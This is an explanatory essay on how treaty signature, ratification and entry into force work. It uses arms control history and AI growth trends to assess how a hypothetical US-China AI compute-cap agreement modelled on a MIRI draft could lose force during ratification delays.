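# Ratification delay and fast-moving AI: how states could be bound before an AI treaty enters into force

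## Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Signing one does not usually make it binding. For most arms control treaties, each government signs, seeks approval at home and then ratifies, which means giving its formal international consent. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force, which means it becomes binding on those states. The time from signature to entry into force is the ratification lag, and it can last from a few months to several decades.

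No treaty limiting the most advanced AI systems is in force. If governments negotiated one, it would probably need to be signed and ratified before it entered into force, and developers could keep building stronger systems in the meantime.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the rules for these steps. It opened for signature in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. The United States has never ratified it but accepts parts of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as legal obligations.

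### One treaty from start to finish

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, went through every stage.

Negotiation was the first and longest stage in making the chemical weapons treaty. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), chemical weapons reached the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks in 1968 and got their own working group in March 1980. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations before states agreed on a text. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, drew on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and found that most arms control instruments take decades to make. States work out definitions and verification methods early, then wait until a deal is politically possible, and the draft binds no one in the meantime.

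Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. Under the Vienna Convention, it requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, normally a two-thirds vote. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted the chemical weapons text on 3 September 1992. A United Nations General Assembly resolution then asked the Secretary-General, as depositary (the official who keeps a treaty and receives the ratifications), to open it for signature in Paris. Adoption did not limit any state's chemical weapons, but it did bring some procedural clauses into operation, such as those on how states join the treaty and when it enters into force, because these must apply before the rest of the treaty does.

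The signing ceremony opened on 13 January 1993. The Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the United States, China and Russia among the states that signed that day. Israel also signed that day but has never ratified. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, as this one did, a signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process. The one immediate duty it creates, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force.

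States can agree that signature alone will bind them, or they can bind themselves by exchanging notes. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose an exchange of notes because it is quick, and sometimes because it avoids a vote in the legislature. For more serious matters, they normally require ratification.

Domestic approval is the stage people most often confuse with ratification. In the United States, the Senate gives "advice and consent" to a treaty, and the president then ratifies it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, more than four years after the American signature. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* lists 28 conditions attached to the approval. Several required President Clinton to certify certain points to Congress before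 he could ratify, including that no sample from an inspection in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. He also had to certify that inspectors on a challenge inspection (a visit that another party demands because it suspects a violation) would need a criminal search warrant if the site's owner refused them entry. Senators had also considered and dropped five "killer" conditions that would have prevented ratification.

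So by the evening of 24 April the United States had approved the treaty at home, but its obligations to other states had not changed. Clinton made the certifications on 25 April, and the American ratification reached the UN the same day. RFE/RL (1997) reported that the Russian State Duma also voted that day to postpone Russia's ratification, citing "very difficult economic conditions".

A state's consent takes international effect when it hands the document to the depositary, but the treaty's main obligations do not apply until the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention calls a state a "contracting State" once it has consented to be bound, and a "party" once the treaty is also in force for it. Fiji signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 January 1993 and ratified it six days later, then waited more than four years as a contracting State for the treaty to enter into force.

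Fiji was waiting for the entry-into-force condition to be met. States can set any condition they like, and if they set none, the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented. Under *Article XXI*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the convention would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The waiting period gave other governments time to ratify before that date, and the United States and China both did so with four days to spare. Cuba ratified on 29 April itself, which was too late to avoid the 30-day wait for latecomers, so its obligations began on 29 May. Russia's began on 5 December.

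Once a treaty enters into force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts completed before the treaty entered into force for that state. A treaty can still require a state to destroy a stockpile that exists on that date, because the stockpile is a continuing situation.

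A treaty's obligations usually begin well after governments have agreed on the text. This delay creates a difficulty for AI because the technology changes in the meantime.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Technological change during that delay was a mild problem, because a shell filled with nerve agent was still the same weapon four years later. An AI developer can train several generations of models in that time, and each training run that ends before entry into force is a completed act. States can start earlier, for example by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention.

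### Binding and political agreements

An agreement, such as an exchange of notes, can be legally binding without ratification. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, its legal force depends on whether the governments intended to create legal rights and duties. The document's title does not determine this. The 1992 Rio Declaration sets out aspirations and is not binding, while the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

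A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may lose trust or provoke retaliation, but it has not broken international law. Because political commitments need no ratification, they can take effect on the day leaders announce them. A US-China dialogue on AI could produce such commitments without a treaty.

Governments' intentions can be hard to determine, sometimes because the governments preferred to leave them vague. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, was still discussing in 2025 which indicators distinguish a treaty from a non-binding agreement. In June 2026 Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements that the commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. Because the distinction exists but is somewhat unclear,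 it helps for governments to state in the text which kind of agreement they intend.

### The example agreement

A specific example makes it easier to judge ways of binding states early. Suppose the United States and China lead an AI agreement with four duties: a cap on the computing used to train a model, declarations of large AI data centres, inspections, and a technical body that the members fund. No such agreement exists, but the content comes from a draft published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that using present methods to build AI far more capable than humans would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft aims to postpone such systems, possibly for decades.

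| Duty | Terms in the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training cap | No training run above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP |
| Declarations | A register of every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of entry into force, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Inspections | Continuous on-site checks at declared sites, plus challenge inspections with the Executive Council's approval |
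| Technical body | A Coalition Technical Body, with money from the members of the Executive Council |

The full draft also restricts AI research, controls chip manufacturing and provides for sanctions or, as a last resort, military action against a project to build superintelligence. The example agreement leaves these out, which makes it weaker than what MIRI wants. Scher and colleagues regard the research restrictions as necessary because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

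A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The draft's upper threshold, 10^24, is a trillion trillion operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, while a developer can at least estimate the number of operations.

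The cap is low relative to existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. They set the cap below the frontier partly as a buffer. Even so, they expect that by the time an agreement took effect, a model trained at the cap would be more capable than one trained at the cap today, "potentially much more". For models that already exist on that date, they propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on any further training. This is only a partial remedy, because developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of many of these models, and a treaty cannot undo the copying.

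The operations used in a training run leave little trace once it is over, so the draft relies on counting chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an H100, an NVIDIA AI chip that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all private individuals can afford.

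The number 16 comes from calculating how long training runs would take. On assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 training operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week but would find the upper one impractical.

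Counting is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a narrow supply chain, and frontier training needs thousands of them. NVIDIA designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using a critical type of machine that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this picture somewhat. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A limit of 16 is well below what satellites and power records can reveal, so the draft relies on domestic law enforcement, sales records and whistleblowers to find smaller sites.

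An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Its decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto the technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower a threshold immediately and keep it lowered for up to thirty days without the council's approval. The provision is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but under the draft nobody could use it until the agreement was in force.

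The declarations have the same weakness, because the 120 days run from entry into force. If the agreement took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the first registers of chips would be due about four years and seven months after signing. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the draft's fifteen articles, describes no article on entry into force. Without one, the agreement would enter into force under the Vienna Convention's default rule, only after every negotiating state had consented to be bound.

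The draft is one of several proposals. Under others, governments would license AI developers, strengthen defences against misuse first, or build advanced AI in a single international project. Some people would prefer that the United States race ahead while slowing its rivals. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They present it as an end point, to be reached in stages through smaller measures.

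## How long arms control treaties take to enter into force

The time arms control treaties take to enter into force varies widely, with several years roughly the middle of the range. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took 66 days, the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years and three months after it opened for signature, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took more than sixteen years. Several signed treaties have never entered into force.

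### What the lag includes

For a multilateral treaty, the ratification lag runs from the day the treaty opens for signature to the day it enters into force. It doesn't include negotiating the text beforehand or carrying out the obligations afterward. Someone who says that a treaty "took ten years" may be counting all three periods.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed far more time for reductions than it took to negotiate and ratify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue written for the US Congress, the two governments agreed in March 2009 to seek a new treaty and finished the text about thirteen months later. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, a ratification lag of ten months. Each side then had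 seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026), so the reduction period took up almost half of its life.

Even the ten-month lag prolonged a gap in inspections. START I, which let each side inspect the other's forces, had expired on 5 December 2009. A less detailed 2002 treaty still limited deployed warheads, but it had no inspections of its own. So for fourteen months the two countries had no treaty in force that let them inspect each other's long-range nuclear weapons.

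The Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years to enter into force, and each party then had only nine months to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful uses. The example AI agreement would probably have a timeline more like this one. A developer could comply with a training cap immediately by not starting a run, and chip declarations would be due within 120 days. Nearly all the delay after signing would therefore be ratification lag.

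A treaty can also enter into force long before or long after a particular state ratifies it. The Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, entered into force in February 1928, less than three years after signature, but the United States did not ratify it until 1975. The United States ratified the Open Skies Treaty in 1993, but the treaty did not enter into force until 2002 because it needed more ratifications from other states. For an AI agreement, the date of entry into force matters less than the dates on which the agreement binds the United States and China.

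### The record

Twelve of the best-known arms control treaties entered into force after the delays below. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2021) gives the dates for the Partial Test Ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Treaty and subject | Signed or opened for signature | Entered into force | Lag | Ratifications needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
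| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water) | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 2 months | The 3 original parties |
| ABM Treaty (missile defences) | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 4 months | 2 |
| INF Treaty (ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range) | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 months | 2 |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 10 months | 2 |
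| Arms Trade Treaty (arms exports) | 3 June 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 1 year 7 months | 50 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 1 year 8 months | 43, including the US, UK and USSR |
| Biological Weapons Convention, BWC | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 2 years 11 months | 22, including the US, UK and USSR |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, TPNW | 20 Sept 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 3 years 4 months | 50 |
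| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 3 years 4 months | 2 at signing, 5 after the USSR broke up |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 65 |
| Open Skies Treaty (unarmed observation flights) | 24 Mar 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | 9 years 9 months | 20, including every state with a large quota of flights |
| Threshold Test Ban (large underground nuclear tests) | 3 July 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | 16 years 5 months | 2 |

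Counting from the TPNW's adoption on 7 July 2017, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) does, would add only about two and a half months to the time it took to enter into force.

Half of these treaties took less than two years to enter into force. The median was about two years and four months. The mean was about three years and nine months, but the Threshold Test Ban alone adds more than a year to it.

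### The treaties missing from the average

Four other treaties belong in any fair count, and none of them has ever entered into force:

- SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, signed on 18 June 1979. The United States never ratified it.
- START II, signed on 3 January 1993. A less detailed treaty replaced it in 2002.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), open for signature since 24 September 1996. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and the Congressional Research Service counts 35.
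- The adapted CFE Treaty, signed on 19 November 1999, a revision of the limits on tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. NATO members withheld ratification while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

The average lag between signature and entry into force can't include treaties that have not entered into force. These are the slowest cases, so leaving them out makes the average too low. Someone who estimated the wait for an organ transplant by asking only people who had received one would make the same mistake.

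Including the four treaties that never entered into force raises the median delay from two years and four months to three years and four months. The median can include them because it depends only on rank, and they rank as the slowest. A mean would require a number of months for each treaty, which these four don't have.

The correction matters most for bilateral treaties. Five of the twelve treaties in the table began as bilateral US-Soviet or US-Russian treaties, and their median lag is ten months, compared with nearly three years for the seven multilateral ones. That gap disappears when SALT II and START II are added to the bilateral group, and the CTBT and the adapted CFE Treaty to the multilateral group, because both medians then come to about three years and four months. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures, but the bilateral treaties either went through within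 a year or ran into serious trouble.

The choice of treaties also affects the answer. SIPRI's list includes seven others with exact dates that tend to get less attention:

| Treaty | Lag |
| --- | --- |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 8 months |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 1 year 3 months |
| Convention on hostile environmental modification (1977) | 1 year 5 months |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 1 year 7 months |
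| Geneva Protocol (1925) | 2 years 8 months |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1981) | 2 years 8 months |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) | 6 years 11 months |

With these included, the median for treaties that entered into force falls to one year and eight months, or about two years and eight months if the four failures are counted. So "typically multi-year" is fair if it means around two or three years, but it doesn't reliably predict the lag for any single treaty, because lags vary by a factor of nearly a hundred.

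### Why some treaties were quick

How quickly a treaty enters into force depends less on how many states sign it than on which states must ratify it first. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was open to every state, and more than 120 eventually joined. But only the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had to ratify it before it entered into force, and all three had negotiated it and wanted it.

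The treaty entered into force quickly, but without France and China, and neither was on SIPRI's list of parties in January 2021. China carried out its first nuclear test, in the atmosphere, a year after the treaty entered into force. The TPNW has a similar weakness. It needed only fifty ratifications to enter into force, and none came from a nuclear-armed state, so its forty months are the time that fifty states without nuclear weapons took to ratify a ban on them.

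Drafters can keep a treaty from taking effect without essential states by naming those states and requiring them all to ratify first, but then any one of them can delay the treaty for all the others. The CTBT is the extreme case. The Open Skies Treaty had a milder version of this rule and could not enter into force until Russia ratified it in 2001.

The number of ratifications a treaty needs is by itself a weak predictor of how long it will take to enter into force. The Arms Trade Treaty and the TPNW both needed fifty, but the TPNW took more than twice as long. START I needed only two when the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up five months later, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries, and the treaty could not enter into force until all four had joined.

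Amending a treaty can start the wait again. In July 2005 the parties to the nuclear material convention adopted amendments extending it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic storage. The amendments entered into force in May 2016, almost eleven years later. Such a delay would be a serious problem for an AI agreement if each change to a compute threshold had to be ratified.

### Research on delay

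There are a few dozen arms control treaties at most, too few to separate one cause of delay from another, but there are thousands of investment treaties. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise legal protection to each other's investors, dating from 1959 to 2007 and involving 176 states. Because the terms of these treaties are fairly uniform, differences in delay are more likely to come from the countries than from the text.

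About half of such treaties enter into force within two years. By 2007, nearly 80 percent of the sample had entered into force, more than nine in ten of them in less than five years. The treaties still not in force were a mix of recent and very old ones, including one that France and Chad signed in 1960.

Haftel and Thompson kept these unfinished treaties in their analysis. They used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a treaty will enter into force in a given month if it has not already done so. A treaty signed in 2000 and still pending in 2007 counts as taking at least seven years. This largely avoids the bias that affects a simple average, because researchers don't have to drop pending treaties or guess when they will enter into force.

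More demanding domestic procedures clearly delayed entry into force. Haftel and Thompson scored each country from 0, where the government can ratify without the legislature, to 3, where it needs a supermajority. They gave each pair of countries the higher of the two scores, on the assumption that the country with more hurdles determines how long ratification takes. When neither government needs legislative approval, their model predicts that almost all treaties will be in force within five years. When at least one needs a majority in two chambers, it predicts that only about half will be. The United States scores 3 because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so any treaty between the United States and China would have the top score whatever the Chinese procedure.

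Allies also ratified faster than other pairs, as did countries that voted alike in the UN General Assembly. These findings are also discouraging for a US-China agreement. However, larger economies ratified faster, which Haftel and Thompson explain by saying that the governments of these countries are better at finding out in advance what might go wrong.

Even capable governments misjudge whether a treaty partner will ratify. American negotiators told Haftel and Thompson that they begin talks only when they expect ratification, and that a partner's failure to ratify usually surprises them. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992. The Senate approved it quickly despite needing a two-thirds vote, but the Russian Duma still had not approved it almost twenty years later. Records varied widely by country. All 15 of Japan's investment treaties were in force, while Brazil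 had ratified none of the 14 it signed in the 1990s.

The five-year figures may be too pessimistic for an AI treaty. Investment treaties are routine and few presidents stake much on them, while a president who had made an AI agreement a priority would push much harder. However, Haftel and Thompson expect treaties that demand larger changes to meet more resistance, and capping the training of AI models would be a very large change. They also point out that leaders have reasons to stall when a treaty has many members. A leader can sign to get the credit while counting on someone else to block the treaty, or can delay ratification to bargain for better terms.

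A more recent study, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), looks at arms control itself, but it measures the share of signatories that have not ratified (the "ratification gap") rather than delay. It uses a database of 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to test whether the gap depends on the number of verification mechanisms, on procedures for compliance and disputes, or on whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral.

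None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak. This is mildly good news for the example agreement, because there is no sign that strict inspections discourage states from ratifying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap, but their data could not test this, so they rely on earlier literature and individual cases.

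The result is a poor guide to how long ratification takes. The Outer Space Treaty has one of the largest gaps in the database, at 27 percent, yet it entered into force in about eight months. Of the 44 states whose ratification the CTBT requires, 41 have signed and 35 have ratified, a gap of only 15 percent, yet the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. Whether a few holdouts can block a treaty depends on its entry-into-force condition, which was not among the features Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested.

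Another reason for caution is that the statistical study was done in only two days. The database also includes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has a gap of 100 percent only because its negotiators designed it as a political agreement that would not need ratification. Large gaps are concentrated in a handful of agreements, so any effect of design would be hard to detect even if one exists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI differs importantly from arms control because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

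### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty on AI is already going through ratification. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Ten signatories joined that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after another three months have passed.

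The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications, including three by the Council's member states, to enter into force. So far only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, not including China, and no other ratifications. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027, almost two years and seven months after it opened for signature.

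This is slow for such an undemanding treaty. The convention requires only five ratifications, a tenth of the number the TPNW needed. It obliges parties to assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses should be banned, but it does not limit training compute. The European Union has declared that it will apply these duties to private companies through its existing AI Act and other EU law. Each party's first report is due within two years of joining, so the first reports might not arrive until 2029.

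The convention shows that a treaty can be slow to enter into force even when it needs few ratifications and its subject is urgent. It is only one case, though, and governments may be in no hurry because little would change on the day it entered into force. An agreement that leaders signed in alarm might move much faster. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

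### Where a US-China agreement would fall

The example agreement's structure is closest to that of the Partial Test Ban. Two governments would lead it, and others could join later. If the text allowed it to enter into force once the United States and China had ratified, the lag could be less than a year. Without such a clause, every negotiating state would have to ratify first, and a similar condition kept the adapted CFE Treaty from ever entering into force.

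Inspections would not necessarily delay an AI treaty's entry into force. The INF Treaty had unusually intrusive inspections for its time, and it entered into force less than six months after it was signed.

The relationship between the United States and China is a bigger worry. Of the seven treaties above that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia, three entered into force within a year, two took more than three years, and two never entered into force. Those governments had decades of practice at negotiating nuclear limits. The United States and China have no comparable history. According to the Congressional Research Service, when the first Trump administration invited China to take part in nuclear arms control, China refused, saying that it had far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia.

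Any delay in entry into force would also delay the register of AI chips, which is due 120 days afterward. At the INF Treaty's pace, governments would have to declare their clusters about ten months after signing. The deadline would come fourteen months after signing at New START's pace, and three years and eight months after at START I's. Negotiators would be unwise to assume the INF pace, since even experienced ones have often failed to foresee trouble with ratification.

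## How far AI moves while a treaty waits

At recent rates, the computing power used to train a leading AI model would grow almost fourfold in the ten months New START took to enter into force. It would grow about a thousandfold in the four years and three months the Chemical Weapons Convention took. Other measures of AI progress count different things and give quite different numbers.

### Growth rates

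Most of the figures on computing come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The first three rates below are from its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), dated 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published the fourth in January 2026.

| What is growing | Rate | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times a year | Since 2020 |
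| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | Since 2024 |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | Since September 2024 |
| Length of software task that models can complete | Doubles every 131 days | Since 2023 |

The compute used for a single training run can grow faster than industry-wide chip sales for a while, because a developer can give the run a larger share of the available chips and keep them running for longer.

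The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score, which grows linearly, by a fixed number of points a year. Fourteen points is a large difference on this scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 162, a gap of only four points.

Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, in 2.1 years.

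### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work. The model is usually several times faster than a person, and it may be much worse at two-hour tasks outside software.

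The 131-day doubling time has a range of 107 to 161 days. It also depends on the starting year. METR gets about seven months counting from 2019 and 89 days counting from 2024.

The best models then became too capable for the test to measure well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

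On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

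The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

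### Growth during the lag

For anything that multiplies by a steady amount each year, the calculation is:

growth during the lag = (yearly rate)^(lag in years)

The ABM Treaty took 130 days to enter into force. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that time.

| Treaty | Lag | Training compute | Chips sold per quarter | Capabilities index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
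| ABM Treaty | 130 days | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | +5 points |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | +7 points |
| New START | 10 months | 3.8 times | 2.1 times | +12 points |
| START I | 3.35 years | 220 times | 21 times | +47 points |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4.3 years | 1,000 times | 51 times | +60 points |

The table illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Small errors in the yearly rate become large ones over several years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4 to 6 times a year. The width of that range makes little difference over New START's lag (3.2 to 4.4 times), but over the chemical weapons treaty's lag the result ranges from 380 to 2,200 times.

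Extrapolating METR's time horizon in the same way soon gives absurd results. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow about 4,000-fold over the chemical weapons treaty's lag. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would become eighty working years, and METR could never time a person on a task that long.

The extrapolation is more believable over ten months, because similar growth has just happened. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that in January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. By November, on a revised set of tasks, it was about a working week, roughly eight times as long. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. So an expert's forecast went out of date in about the time one of the quicker arms control treaties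 took to enter into force. Negotiators writing technical limits into a treaty would have to forecast at least as far ahead.

Delay could harm an AI agreement in three ways. Its terms could go out of date, developers could race to finish work before the limits apply, and the balance of power between the parties could shift until one of them no longer wants the deal.

### Terms that go out of date

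The example agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit AI capabilities less by the time the agreement entered into force, because each year better algorithms and training data let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, a model trained at the cap after New START's lag would match one that needed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. After the chemical weapons treaty's lag, it would match one that needed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, or 110 times the cap, even though the cap's wording had not changed.

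The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which runs go unmonitored, is a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a 10^22 FLOP run will match what a 10^24 FLOP run achieved at signing after about four years and two months, slightly less time than the chemical weapons treaty took to enter into force. After that, a developer could, without telling anyone, train a model at the limit of what negotiators meant to allow. The largest undeclared cluster could do it in about a week, instead of the two years it would have needed at signing.

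All of this depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year, with an overall expectation of about 20. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess rose to 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts gains from the core learning algorithm at about 30 percent a year since 2018 and attributes much of the rest to better data and one-off changes.

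| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over New START's lag | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 17 years 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.5 times | 4 years 2 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 6.8 times | 2 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20 times | 12 times | 1 year 6 months |

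The higher estimates probably exaggerate how fast a cap would erode, because some innovations help more as models get larger. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of what looks like new invention may therefore be developers getting more out of an old one by training bigger models, which a cap would prevent.

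Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also appears as an efficiency gain, but someone must train the larger model first. During a long ratification delay, developers could train large models and then distil them into small ones that fit under the cap, unless the agreement prohibited this.

A fixed reporting threshold has a different problem, because it catches more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranged from 61 to 528 depending on investment and the number of developers. A regulator that planned for 30 models at signing could face several times as many when the treaty enters into force, most of them well behind the frontier by then.

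A treaty that capped training would also leave developers free to run far more copies of the models they already had. Epoch AI found that over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Racing to beat the deadline

A company that expects a ban on large training runs has a good reason to finish one first. Under the MIRI draft, it could keep using the model, and its competitors could not lawfully train anything bigger afterwards. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the proposed cap, so a model of that size could remain valuable for years.

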